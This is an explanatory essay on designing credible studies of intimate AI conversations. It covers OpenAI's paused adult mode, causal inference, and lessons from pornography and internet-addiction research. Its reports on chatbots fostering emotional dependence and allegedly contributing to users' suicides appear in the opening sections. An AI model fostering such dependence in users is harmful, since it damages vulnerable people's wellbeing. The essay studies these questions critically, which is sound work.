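# How a developer could credibly study the psychological effects of intimate AI conversations

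## Intimate AI conversations and the problem of showing what they cause

An intimate AI conversation is a romantic, sexual or deeply personal exchange between a person and an AI system. People have these conversations on companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer characters to talk to, and on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which most people use for practical help. An AI companion is any AI system that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not it was designed for that. Critics fear that companions make people dependent and displace human relationships. Others think they comfort lonely people, or that using them is an adult's own business. Nobody has yet shown how months or years of such conversations affect people.

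### OpenAI's adult mode

The gap became a practical problem in October 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults. Altman wrote that the company was confident it could keep minors out, and tied the change to a principle to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. Hours before the announcement, the company had introduced a council of advisers on wellbeing and AI.

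That council learned the state of the plan in January 2026, and its members objected unanimously. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that they argued AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and minors would find ways around any barrier. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the same reporting in describing the members as "furious" because OpenAI meant to go ahead regardless. OpenAI's own employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the displacement of real relationships as time with the AI replaced time with people.

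Nearly all of these are predictions about cause and effect, and they may well be right. But an adviser who said erotic chat would make people dependent and an executive who said adults could handle it disagreed about a fact, and neither had a long-term study to settle it.

In late March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely paused its plan to release an adult chatbot. It told the Financial Times that it would study the effects of "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" on people over the long term before deciding about the product. The company also said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

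The company had other reasons besides research. Engineers had trouble getting models to produce erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. The Decoder notes that the software that estimates users' ages sometimes classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that amounts to some 12 million teenagers. Investors saw a "relatively small upside", and at least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web interprets the talk of research as a way to make a retreat look better, which is plausible, but the study would be worth doing whatever led the company to promise it.

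So far there is little sign of it. OpenAI had "nothing further to add" when the news agency AFP asked for details that same week, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears to have published no study, protocol or new date. Its best-known research on emotional use, with the MIT Media Lab, came out in 2025, before it shelved the feature.

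### What counts as intimate, and how common it is

In that earlier work, OpenAI used the term "affective use" for any use of AI that involves emotional engagement. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2025) that erotic content belongs in the same category. The category covers very different uses. A man who asks for an explicit story and then closes the window has had a sexual exchange but formed no attachment. A widow who talks to a chatbot every night about her late husband may be deeply attached to it without any sexual exchange. Someone with a long-standing AI girlfriend has both the sexual exchanges and the attachment. There is no reason to expect all these uses to have the same effect, and OpenAI's phrase "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" already covers two research questions.

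The terms used for harm need the same care. People form meaningful connections with chatbots, but *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found no evidence that these bonds amount to attachment in the psychologist's sense or to a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. It helps to distinguish heavy use from emotional dependence and problematic use. Heavy use refers only to hours, so a lonely night-shift worker could be a heavy user without having a problem. Emotional dependence means distress at separation from the AI and a felt need for it. Problematic use means that the person cannot control their use and that it damages their daily life.

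Intimate use appears to be a small part of how people use general chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. An earlier analysis of nearly 40 million conversations found little evidence of people seeking empathy, affection or support, and found emotional bonds mainly in a small group who used the voice feature heavily, according to The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*.

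These figures are easy to misread because they are shares of messages, not of people. If 1.9% of messages are personal, every user might write one such message in fifty, or one user in fifty might write nothing else. The percentage would be the same in both cases, though the second is the worrying one. The category is also a poor match for intimate AI conversations. It presumably includes requests for advice about a quarrel with a human husband, while a count of ChatGPT messages leaves out sexual role-play on Replika. Message counts from a service that restricts erotica are also a poor measure of the demand for it.

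Neither count separates companionship from romantic or sexual use, so we can't tell from them how many people an adult mode would affect. The number could be large even if the share is tiny, since one percent of 100 million users is a million people. A small share also makes these users hard to study through random sampling. If one user in fifty holds intimate conversations, a random sample of 5,000 users will contain about a hundred of them, too few to support many conclusions.

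### Why a correlation is not enough

OpenAI's first study of emotional attachment grew out of a voice feature introduced in May 2024. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that outside testers thanked the humanlike voice more often than the text version, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, the company and MIT researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to report more emotional dependence, problematic use and loneliness.

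MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against reading the links as proof that more use does harm. Among other limitations, the study had no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot.

The effect of an AI companion on a person is the difference between her year with it and the same year without it. Nobody can observe both years, so researchers use other people to estimate the missing one. Their whole argument depends on whether those people are a fair comparison.

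In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely in January. A companion app becomes available. Half of the lonely adults (100 people) and one in eight of the other 800 (another 100) start using it. In this example, the app has no effect on anyone's mood, but lonely people have a higher risk of depression. By December, 40% of the lonely adults are depressed, compared with 10% of the others, whether or not they use the app.

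| Depressed in December | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely in January | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Not lonely in January | 10 of 100 | 70 of 700 |
| Everyone | 50 of 200 (25%) | 110 of 800 (14%) |

A survey in December would find depression nearly twice as common among users as among non-users, although the app's true effect is zero. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here loneliness, drives both the use and the outcome, so the two are correlated. It arises through self-selection, because people chose whether to use the app. Confounding can even hide a benefit. If the app had cut depression among its lonely users from 40% to 30%, depression would still be more common among users (20%) than non-users (14%).

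Selection also affects who stops using an app. In the earlier example of an app that does nothing, 30 of the 50 depressed users might delete it in November because nothing cheers them up any more. The December survey would then find depression in 20 of 170 current users (12%) and 140 of 830 non-users (17%), so the app would seem to protect against depression even though it has no effect.

An analyst who measured loneliness in January can remove the false effect by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, as in the first row of the table. This works in the example because loneliness is the only confounder. Real users may also differ from non-users in shyness, grief, a recent divorce or many other ways, and the analyst can't adjust for differences that weren't measured.

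Adjusting for how people felt in January also does not protect against reverse causation, where the supposed outcome causes the use. Suppose twenty people were fine in January, became depressed in March, and downloaded the app in April to have someone to talk to at night. In December they would count as depressed users, even though the depression came first. Researchers could find the order only by asking repeatedly through the year.

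### What chance assignment does

A randomised experiment avoids these problems because participants don't choose whether to use the app. If the researcher randomly assigns 500 of the 1,000 adults to use it, each half will contain about 100 lonely people and 400 others. By December about 80 people in each half, or 16%, are depressed, and the researcher correctly concludes that the app had no effect. Random assignment also balances shyness, grief and divorce, even if nobody thought to consider them. The balance is only approximate. With 500 people in each group, a gap of four percentage points in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, which is why such studies need many participants.

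Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 625 active ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and the fourteen-day group ended up less lonely. This is much better evidence of a cause than the correlation in the earlier study, but it concerns a different habit, because 84.4% of the participants named productivity as their most frequent use.

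A researcher can easily lose this advantage in the analysis. Suppose that, among the 500 people randomly assigned to get the app, a researcher compares those who wrote for two hours a day with those who barely opened it. Access to the app was random, but time spent using it was not. Lonely people will probably write more, which brings back the confounding. Time spent using the app is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the assigned condition can change it. The correlation between daily time and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT work has this weakness, even though it comes from a planned study.

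Adjusting for a post-treatment variable can also hide a real harm. If a companion app makes people miserable because they stop seeing their friends, comparing only people who spend equal time with friends removes that harm from the estimate. The safe analysis compares everyone who was given the app, including those who never opened it, with everyone who was not. Researchers call the result the intention-to-treat effect.

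### How large, and who decided what to look for

Studies of mood and loneliness use different questionnaires, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores on a loneliness scale have an SD of 10 points and the app raises the average by one point, the effect is 0.1 SD. This is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, it moves the average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile of the comparison group. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to the 69th percentile.

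A small average effect can still matter. If severe loneliness is defined as a score more than two standard deviations (SD) above the average, about 2.3% of people are severely lonely. Shifting the whole population up by 0.1 SD raises that to about 2.9%, or some 6,000 more people in every million users. An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The same 0.1 SD results if everybody becomes slightly lonelier, or if one person in twenty becomes lonelier by two SD and the rest don't change. Those are very different findings for someone deciding whether to release a product.

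A good experiment can also give a wrong answer, without any dishonesty, when a team measures many outcomes. Suppose it measures twenty, including loneliness, sleep, self-esteem and hours with friends. By the usual standard, each has a 5% chance of showing an effect where none exists. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If that one is sleep, the team then writes its paper about sleep, probably with a sensible theory of why it was the right outcome to study. The remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis, made before anyone has seen the data. Readers can then check whether the team planned to focus on sleep from the beginning.

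### Four tests of credibility

A study of intimate AI conversations deserves belief to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. The design isolates a cause, so that the people it compares differ in their conversations with the AI and not in who they were beforehand.
2. The measures capture harm, and not merely long hours or fondness for a chatbot.
3. The researchers protect the participants.
4. The researchers would have published the result whichever way it fell.

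The finding about daily time in the 2025 research by OpenAI and MIT does not isolate a cause. The research is stronger in its measures, because it asked about dependence, problematic use and loneliness as well as counting hours. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing an unflattering correlation, although this does not rule out other unflattering results that it did not publish.

The demands also conflict. The most reliable way to learn whether an erotic chatbot makes lonely people dependent is to give it to a randomly chosen group of them and wait a year. If the advisers were right in January 2026, that experiment would harm some participants. Excluding everyone who seems fragile would protect those people, but researchers would then learn nothing about them, and the advisers' worst fear was about such users.

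Developers start with the least trust when it comes to publication. According to The Decoder, Altman had suggested that erotic content would raise growth and revenue, so a finding of safety could reopen a market, while a finding of harm could be shown to a jury. Even if the company is sincere, an outsider who reads its reassuring paper cannot tell whether it would have published a worrying one unless, before the first participant signed up, it gave up the power to withhold the results.

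## What pornography research shows about proving harm

Like OpenAI, several governments have found that they knew too little about the effects of sexual material. Mulvey and Haugaard (1986) describe these earlier inquiries in *Report of the Surgeon General's Workshop on Pornography and Public Health*. A US commission funded new research and concluded in 1970 that there was no reliable evidence that explicit material played a significant role in causing sexual crime. A British committee reached a similar conclusion in 1979. Critics said that the US commission's studies were badly designed and that the British committee had left out relevant research. In 1985 a Canadian committee decided that the research was too contradictory to guide policy, and the following year the US Surgeon General brought twenty specialists together to review the evidence again.

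After forty years, researchers still disagree about whether pornography causes harm. Anyone planning to study intimate AI conversations can learn from their dispute, because they have tried most of the study designs available.

### Six weeks of films

In the usual experiment of the early 1980s, students watched a sexual film and filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. Dolf Zillmann, a communication researcher at Indiana University, argued in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (1986) that this could mislead, because some effects might appear only after repeated viewing, while others might fade before they could influence what the viewer did. Zillmann and a colleague, Jennings Bryant, therefore spread the films over six weeks and delayed the questions.

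In their first study, male and female students came in once a week to watch six films of about eight minutes each. One group saw only explicit films, another saw three explicit and three innocuous ones, and the rest saw only innocuous ones. None of the explicit films showed violence or coercion. Three weeks after the last session, the students took part in what they believed was a separate study for the American Bar Association. They read about the rape of a hitchhiker and recommended a prison sentence. Among both men and women, those who had watched the most pornography recommended shorter sentences than those who had watched none.

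The students also estimated how many American adults engaged in various sexual practices, and those who had seen explicit films gave higher figures. Mulvey and Haugaard note that, judging by sex surveys, these viewers were probably closer to the truth about oral and anal sex than the students who had seen none. But the heaviest viewers overestimated group sex and bestiality, which had not appeared in the films. A researcher who reported only that pornography "changes perceptions" would leave out that some estimates were more accurate and others less.

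In a later study, *Effects of prolonged consumption of pornography on family values*, Zillmann and Bryant (1988) used hour-long sessions and also recruited people from outside the university. In the seventh week, they asked participants about marriage and happiness. In the comparison group, 60.0% endorsed marriage as an essential institution, against 38.8% of those who had watched pornography, according to the conference paper that Mulvey and Haugaard printed with their report. The viewers also wanted fewer children and were less satisfied with their partners' looks and sexual performance, but their happiness in the rest of life did not change.

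These effects are surprisingly large for six hours of video. The researchers chose what each participant watched, so self-selection is less of a problem than in a survey. Some remained, however, because many of the non-students withdrew when they learned what the research involved, and Zillmann conceded that those who stayed did not represent the adult population.

Replication was a bigger problem. Daniel Linz and Carol Krafka showed people films on consecutive days and then asked them to recommend a punishment in a rape case. The films made no appreciable difference. Critics suspected that Zillmann and Bryant's students had guessed the purpose of a study presented as separate, since the same experimenter ran both parts in the same building. Bryant tested this by varying the experimenter and the building. Sentences were shorter after pornography in every version, but having the same experimenter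 and place contributed to the effect, so the critics were partly right. Zillmann then suggested that Linz and Krafka had used too ambiguous a rape case, and that their questions about empathy had made participants more sympathetic to the victim. These are sensible suggestions, but he made them after seeing the results. If the effect does depend on how one rape case is worded, it is also a narrow basis for a claim about society.

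Even a perfectly replicable result would not be enough to prove harm outside the laboratory. Nobody in these experiments sentenced a real rapist, and a student who doubts the value of marriage on a questionnaire in week seven may still marry at 29. To show an effect on that student's life, a researcher has to show that the attitude lasts, that it governs conduct, and that films in a laboratory affect people as films they choose at home do. The specialists of 1986 accepted that pornography in which a rape victim appears to enjoy the assault makes viewers more accepting of coercion, but they would not say that such attitudes cause assaults.

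An older experiment measured behaviour and had a much less dramatic result. Married couples watched explicit films once a week for four weeks and recorded their sexual activity in diaries. They had more sex on the days they watched the films, but this effect was negligible by the fourth week. Zillmann fairly objected that the couples had been married for at least ten years and probably had little left to learn, so the result may not apply more widely.

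### A famous result from 63 men

In 1989 the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues Sara Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg reported that men in committed relationships who had looked at nude centrefolds rated their partners as less attractive and said they loved them less. This became one of the main findings behind the claim that pornography damages relationships. According to IFLScience, the finding came from 63 men, and nobody published an attempt to repeat it for 27 years.

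In *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*, Dolan (2017) interviewed Rhonda Balzarini, who had picked the experiment for a class assignment on replication. She and her colleagues repeated it three times, with Kenrick's advice on the materials and about ten times as many participants, and found no effect on men or women.

Published results from small samples often exaggerate the true effect. If a researcher splits 63 men evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups has to reach about 0.5 standard deviations (SD) to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, the experiment can detect it only when chance inflates it about fivefold. A journal that publishes only significant results will therefore publish only the inflated ones. With ten times as many men, a difference of about 0.16 SD would be significant.

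Balzarini did not rule out that the original result was real. Centrefolds may have affected men in 1989 who had seen few of them, but may not affect men who have had the internet since they were twelve. This possibility should worry anyone who studies chatbots, because users have had only a few years to get used to them, and effects found now may also fade.

The question is still open. In a newer experiment, men who watched an explicit film rated their partners lower than men who watched something non-sexual (Dolan, 2025, *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*). A film is a stronger stimulus than a photograph, so both results could be right. But one new experiment is weak evidence against three large replications, and a lower rating after a film doesn't show that a relationship will end.

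### Two reviews of sexual aggression

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to test whether pornography makes men commit rape, so they have mostly relied on surveys. In 2016 Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus pooled 22 of them. According to *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States* (Way, Grubbs and Kraus, 2026), they found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, and that the link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. In 2022, however, Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley reviewed experiments, surveys and crime trends in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* and found no link for non-violent pornography and a weak one for violent pornography. They thought the evidence could not show whether violent material made men aggressive or aggressive men sought it out.

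Two reviews of overlapping evidence can disagree so much partly because averaging 22 studies reduces the error due to chance but not a bias the studies share. If hostile men both watch more pornography and commit more assaults, this confounding affects nearly all the studies, and therefore their average.

A reviewer also has to choose whether to take the raw or the adjusted correlation from each study. Suppose that in a group of men, pornography use and aggression correlate at 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and hostility towards women correlates with each of them at 0.40. Holding hostility constant, the correlation between pornography use and aggression falls to (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40²), or about 0.05. Reviewers working from the same data will therefore report a link if they pool raw correlations, but almost none if they pool adjusted ones.

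The adjusted figure is better only if the hostility came before the pornography. If years of pornography use produced the hostility, adjusting for it removes part of the harm from the estimate. Much of the dispute depends on which came first, and more single-day surveys will not settle it because they cannot distinguish the two cases.

Crime trends have a different weakness, which is that many other things change over the same years. In several countries, sexual violence stayed level or fell while pornography became much easier to get. This is hard to reconcile with a large, simple effect, but Way and colleagues rightly note that it does not show that pornography prevents violence. Mulvey and Haugaard warned in 1986 that even when pornography and rape are correlated across US states, the people who buy the magazines and the people who commit the rapes may be entirely different. The same caution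 applies when pornography and rape move in opposite directions.

Following the same people over time is a better way to find out what came first. In 2021, Taylor Kohut, Ivan Landripet and Aleksandar Štulhofer did this with repeated surveys of two separate samples of Croatian boys, one of 936 and one of 743. Boys with hostile attitudes to women were more likely to report sexual aggression later. Pornography use did not raise the odds, even among boys whose other traits put them at risk. Having two independent samples makes the result much more persuasive than one would. But the study relied on boys to report their own assaults, and sexual aggression is uncommon enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

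The same pattern appears with a less extreme outcome. *Exposure to Pornography and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, a systematic review, lists two one-off US surveys in which viewing pornography, or a particular kind of it, was associated with about twice the odds of sex without a condom. But it also includes a study that followed teenagers in Zagreb and Rijeka over time and found odds ratios of 1.02 and 0.99, where 1 means no difference. That null result is not conclusive either, because the final analyses covered only 246 and 297 of the more than 2,000 teenagers who had enrolled.

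### The variable nobody had asked about

Research on relationships seemed more consistent. Wright led another review in 2017, covering 50 studies. According to PsyPost, it found that men who used more pornography were less satisfied with their sex lives and relationships. It found no such link among women, and no link between pornography use and self-esteem in either sex.

In 2020 the sociologist Samuel Perry pointed out that these studies had generally left out masturbation. Most people who watch pornography masturbate to it, but people also do either without the other. Perry analyzed two large US national surveys that asked about both and found that masturbation was associated with lower relationship happiness. Once he took masturbation into account, pornography use had either no link with happiness or a slightly positive one. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and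 Masturbation* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the link between pornography use and depression also shrinks when masturbation is taken into account.

This result is impressive, and embarrassing for a field that had published so many studies of the subject, but it does not quite rule out harm from pornography. A man may masturbate more because he and his wife have stopped having sex, and use pornography while he does so. In that case, masturbation is a confounder and Perry was right to adjust for it. Or pornography may lead him to masturbate more and lose interest in his wife, in which case Perry's adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. His surveys can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. He did show that researchers had attributed to pornography what might be an effect of masturbation, which usually accompanies it.

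### Shame and self-diagnosed addiction

Many people say they are addicted to pornography, and the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues have spent years studying what they mean. They describe two ways that people develop a pornography problem. Some lose control of their use, so that their work or relationships suffer. Others experience moral incongruence, which is distress from doing what they think is wrong, whatever effect the activity itself has. Bőthe, Koós and colleagues (2021) point out in *International Sex Survey* that someone with the second problem may not use pornography often or compulsively.

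Suppose two men each watch pornography for twenty minutes every Saturday and stop without difficulty. One is not bothered by it. The other believes it is a sin, resolves every Sunday never to do it again, and fails every week. Researchers often measure self-perceived addiction with a short statement such as "I am addicted to internet pornography", according to *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction* (2026). The second man will agree with that statement, and he will also score higher on a depression questionnaire because he feels guilty. Across a few thousand such men, a researcher would find that "addiction" correlates with depression, but much of the correlation would arise because both measures partly reflect shame.

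There is good evidence that this happens. Way and colleagues report that religious users feel more compulsive and more ashamed about their use. *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* (Huțul, Huțul and Holman, 2024) cites a systematic review that linked poor sexual functioning more often to people's belief that their use was a problem than to the use itself. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* (Huțul, Karner-Huțuleac and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 321 people that tested whether problematic use was linked to physical complaints through difficulty managing emotions. This indirect link appeared only among people who strongly disapproved of pornography. Because participants were surveyed only once, the study cannot show that the disapproval caused anything.

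The guilty man's distress is still real, but a company or regulator should draw a different conclusion from it, because a less explicit product would not help him unless he also disapproved less of using it.

Self-reports can also err towards benefit. Wright told PsyPost (2017) that people tend to give defensive, rationalising answers when researchers ask them directly how pornography has affected them. Together with Grubbs's point, this makes reports of either harm or benefit hard to trust, since users who feel harmed may be ashamed and those who feel they benefited may be making excuses.

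The basic measurements are not much better. In 2020 Kohut and several colleagues gave a review of the field's questionnaires the title *Surveying Pornography Use: A Shaky Science Resting on Poor Measurement Foundations*. A US survey in 2022 illustrates the complaint. When it asked men whether they had seen an "X-rated movie" in the past year, 43% said yes. When it asked about pornography and mentioned websites, the figure was 65%. Estimates of how many people have a problem vary even more, as these figures from Way and colleagues show:

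| What the researchers measured | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the cut-off for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder | Men in 42 countries | 8.17% |
| At least some feelings of addiction to pornography | US men who use the internet | 11% |
| Score above the cut-off on the Brief Pornography Screen | US men and women | 17.04% |
| Score above the cut-off on the Brief Pornography Screen | Men in an international sample | 28.92% |

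The Brief Pornography Screen is designed to flag many people so that a clinician can assess them more closely. A journalist could still use its results for an alarming headline that more than a quarter of men have a pornography problem. Researchers have not agreed on how to fix this problem. As recently as August 2026, *Psychological correlates of problematic pornography use* (Sheikhi, Mohammadkhani and Akbari, 2026) sorted 111 samples by whether the questionnaire had measured loss of control or distress.

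### The case that pornography harms some users

Someone who believes that pornography does harm can accept nearly all of this. The strongest version of that view is that pornography harms a minority of users. *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience*, a study of journals from an abstinence forum, starts from the position that most users are not significantly harmed but some develop serious problems. Surveys could still find an average effect near zero if that were true, especially if other users benefit.

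In 2019 the World Health Organization added compulsive sexual behaviour disorder to ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases. People with the disorder persistently fail to control intense sexual urges, which causes marked distress or damages their social or working lives. More than 80% of them also report problematic pornography use, according to Bőthe and colleagues. The ICD-11 guidance excludes distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval, so guilt alone does not justify the diagnosis.

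The equivalent argument for aggression is the confluence model, in which pornography matters chiefly for men who are already hostile to women and drawn to impersonal sex. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* reviews the evidence. In a representative sample of 2,927 young men, the link with aggression appeared among those who scored high on both traits and used a lot of pornography. Averages over all men would largely miss this link. The kind of content may matter too. *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how much violent material people see, because a count of hours doesn't distinguish a couple making love from a simulated rape.

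The diagnosis establishes that some people cannot control their pornography use and suffer for it, but not that pornography caused the problem. ICD-11 classes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder as an impulse control disorder and has no separate diagnosis of pornography addiction. The Croatian samples also did not support the confluence model, since high-risk boys who used more pornography did not become more aggressive. I think the most defensible reading of the model is that a vulnerable minority exists and that nobody has measured how much pornography adds to their troubles.

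### A broadband rollout and a week without pornography

Two studies used stronger designs, but neither measured quite what people wanted to know. In *Broadband Internet: An Information Superhighway to Sex Crime?* (2013), the economists Manudeep Bhuller, Tarjei Havnes, Edwin Leuven and Magne Mogstad used a public programme that brought broadband to different parts of Norway at different times between 2000 and 2008. Limited funding determined much of the timing, so they could compare places that got broadband early with places still waiting. Reports, charges and convictions for sex crimes all rose with internet use.

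This natural experiment deals with confounding far better than a survey does, but it identifies the effect of broadband as a whole. Broadband may have made it easier for victims to report crimes and for offenders to meet victims. Bhuller and his colleagues considered both explanations and judged that the internet had also made some people more likely to offend, plausibly through pornography. They had no record of who watched what, so the link to pornography is an inference. Their result doesn't contradict the falling crime rates that Ferguson and Hartley emphasised, since sex crime can fall across a country and still fall less in the places that got broadband first.

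David Fernandez, Daria Kuss and Mark Griffiths (2023) randomly assigned 176 students who regularly used pornography either to give it up for seven days or to carry on as usual. If pornography were addictive in the way nicotine is, the abstainers should have felt cravings and low moods. Overall, they did not differ from the comparison group. Abstainers who both scored high on problematic use and had been watching daily did have more craving, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication.

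The experiment identifies the effect of asking regular users to stop for a week, but it can't show the effect of ten years of use or the benefits of stopping for good. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a small three-week experiment in which some participants gave up pornography and others gave up their favourite food, so that both groups had to exercise self-denial. Those who gave up pornography reported more commitment to their partners. The comparison with food was clever because three weeks of self-denial might make people feel more committed in general.

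Newer studies examine mood and loneliness, where reverse causation is the main difficulty. *Perceived loneliness, problematic pornography use, and psychological distress in Ecuadorian university students* (Morales-Cevallos, López-Barranco and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 273 students who used pornography on at least three days a week. Loneliness correlated with problematic use at 0.63, and each correlated with distress at over 0.65. The paper fits a model in which lonely students turn to pornography and become more distressed, but acknowledges that its data cannot establish the order. The same correlations would fit a model in which pornography makes students lonely and the loneliness distresses them.

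To find out whether sadness comes before or after a sexual episode, Henry and colleagues asked people about their mood five times a day for four weeks, and again after each episode. This schedule is demanding, and only 22 of the 91 people who opened the first survey supplied usable diaries. Of those 22, 17 came from the phase that recruited through an online forum for people who want to give up pornography. Such people are likely to feel bad after an episode because they disapprove of their own pornography use, as Grubbs's work suggests.

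### From films to AI conversations

One easy way for an AI researcher to avoid some of these mistakes is to ask participants at the start whether they think it is wrong or pathetic to have a romance with a machine. Many people do, including some who are in one, and they may call themselves addicted because they disapprove of what they are doing, as some pornography users do. If the researcher waits until the end to ask, the conversations may already have changed participants' opinions.

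A study of erotic chat should also ask about masturbation and pornography use. Someone who starts using an erotic chatbot may watch an hour less pornography, and if his marriage then improves, the chatbot may have helped only by replacing the videos. The study should also look for benefits, because measuring only dependence and distress would not show whether a companion comforted anyone. Pornography researchers have rarely looked for benefits. Way and colleagues mention a review of 650 articles that found almost no data on sexual education or positive sexual experiences.

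Developers' servers record when each person used the product and what was said, which is a clear advantage over surveys that ask people whether they have seen an X-rated movie. The records still miss whatever the person did on a competitor's app.

The analogy with pornography is weaker for chatbots because they respond to the user. Zillmann and Bryant could show everyone in a group the same films, but a chatbot replies to what each person writes, so two people who use the same app for the same number of minutes may have very different experiences. A lonely man, for example, will tend to steer the conversation towards his loneliness. The content of the chats is therefore a post-treatment variable, like the time spent on them.

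AI companions can also offer more novelty than a fixed collection of pornography. In an experiment for the 1970 commission, male students had access to pornography in fifteen sessions over three weeks, and their interest in the films faded quickly. The investigators took this as a sign that the appetite for pornography corrects itself. Zillmann replied that the men had probably run out of new films. An AI companion can keep producing new scenes and fit them to what the user liked before, so evidence that people tire of a fixed collection gives little reason to expect them to tire of a chatbot.

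Memory is the largest difference between AI companions and pornography. A companion that stores past conversations can ask about a job interview or a sick mother, and the user may come to feel known by it. No pornography study tests the effects of that. The research is therefore a reasonable guide to what explicit content might do, but a poor one to emotional dependence, which OpenAI's advisers feared most. Attachment also complicates the abstinence experiment. A woman who gives up her AI partner for a week may miss him, whereas the students who gave up pornography lost only videos. If her mood drops, the researcher will have to work out whether the cause is withdrawal, grief or the loss of something that was doing her good.

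## What research on problematic internet use and social media shows

Research on internet use is a better guide to emotional dependence than research on pornography, because people go online largely to talk to each other. It also includes experiments with tens of thousands of participants, while pornography research has had none that large.

### The Internet Paradox

In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, then recorded how much each person used them. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Over that time, those who used the internet more began to talk less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet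 mostly to communicate, which usually does people good.

Every family in the study got the internet, so the researchers had no control group and could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. They adjusted for how lonely each person had been at the start, but that doesn't rule out reverse causation, as when a teenager goes online more after falling out with her best friend. The families also started with unusually strong social ties, and few of their friends were online yet, so their time on the internet may have been mostly time away from people they knew.

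The team surveyed the families again in 1998. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, report that most of the harm had disappeared. Heavier users still reported more stress, but their family conversation and social circles no longer suffered. Greater internet use was associated with an increase in depressive symptoms during the first 12 to 18 months and a decrease afterward. The full account appeared in 2002 as *Internet Paradox Revisited*.

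The researchers also tried to run a randomized experiment, which the first study lacked. They recruited households that had just bought a computer and randomly gave half of them free internet service and the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of the households given money had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those given free service. With a gap of only ten percentage points, the two groups would have differed by just 0.03 standard deviations in loneliness even if going online made people 0.3 standard deviations lonelier. The team gave up on the experiment, merged the groups and went back to comparing heavier and lighter users.

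In this newer sample, people who used the internet more reported larger social circles and more face-to-face time with friends and family. Extraverts who used it heavily became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. Kraut's team called this pattern "rich get richer".

The harm may have disappeared because the families learned to use the internet better, or because the internet itself changed. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so the families could probably reach more of their friends online. Following the same families cannot separate these explanations, because they gained experience while the internet was changing. Kiesler and colleagues favoured the second, since the newer sample resembled the old one in its later years. It is also possible that the internet never made anyone lonelier and that the first result came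 from confounding or chance.

### Is internet addiction an illness?

Internet addiction began as a satirical diagnosis. In 1995 the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted criteria for "Internet Addiction Disorder" to a bulletin board for psychologists, according to The Psychologist. He later said it was "ridiculous" to turn every behaviour into a psychiatric condition.

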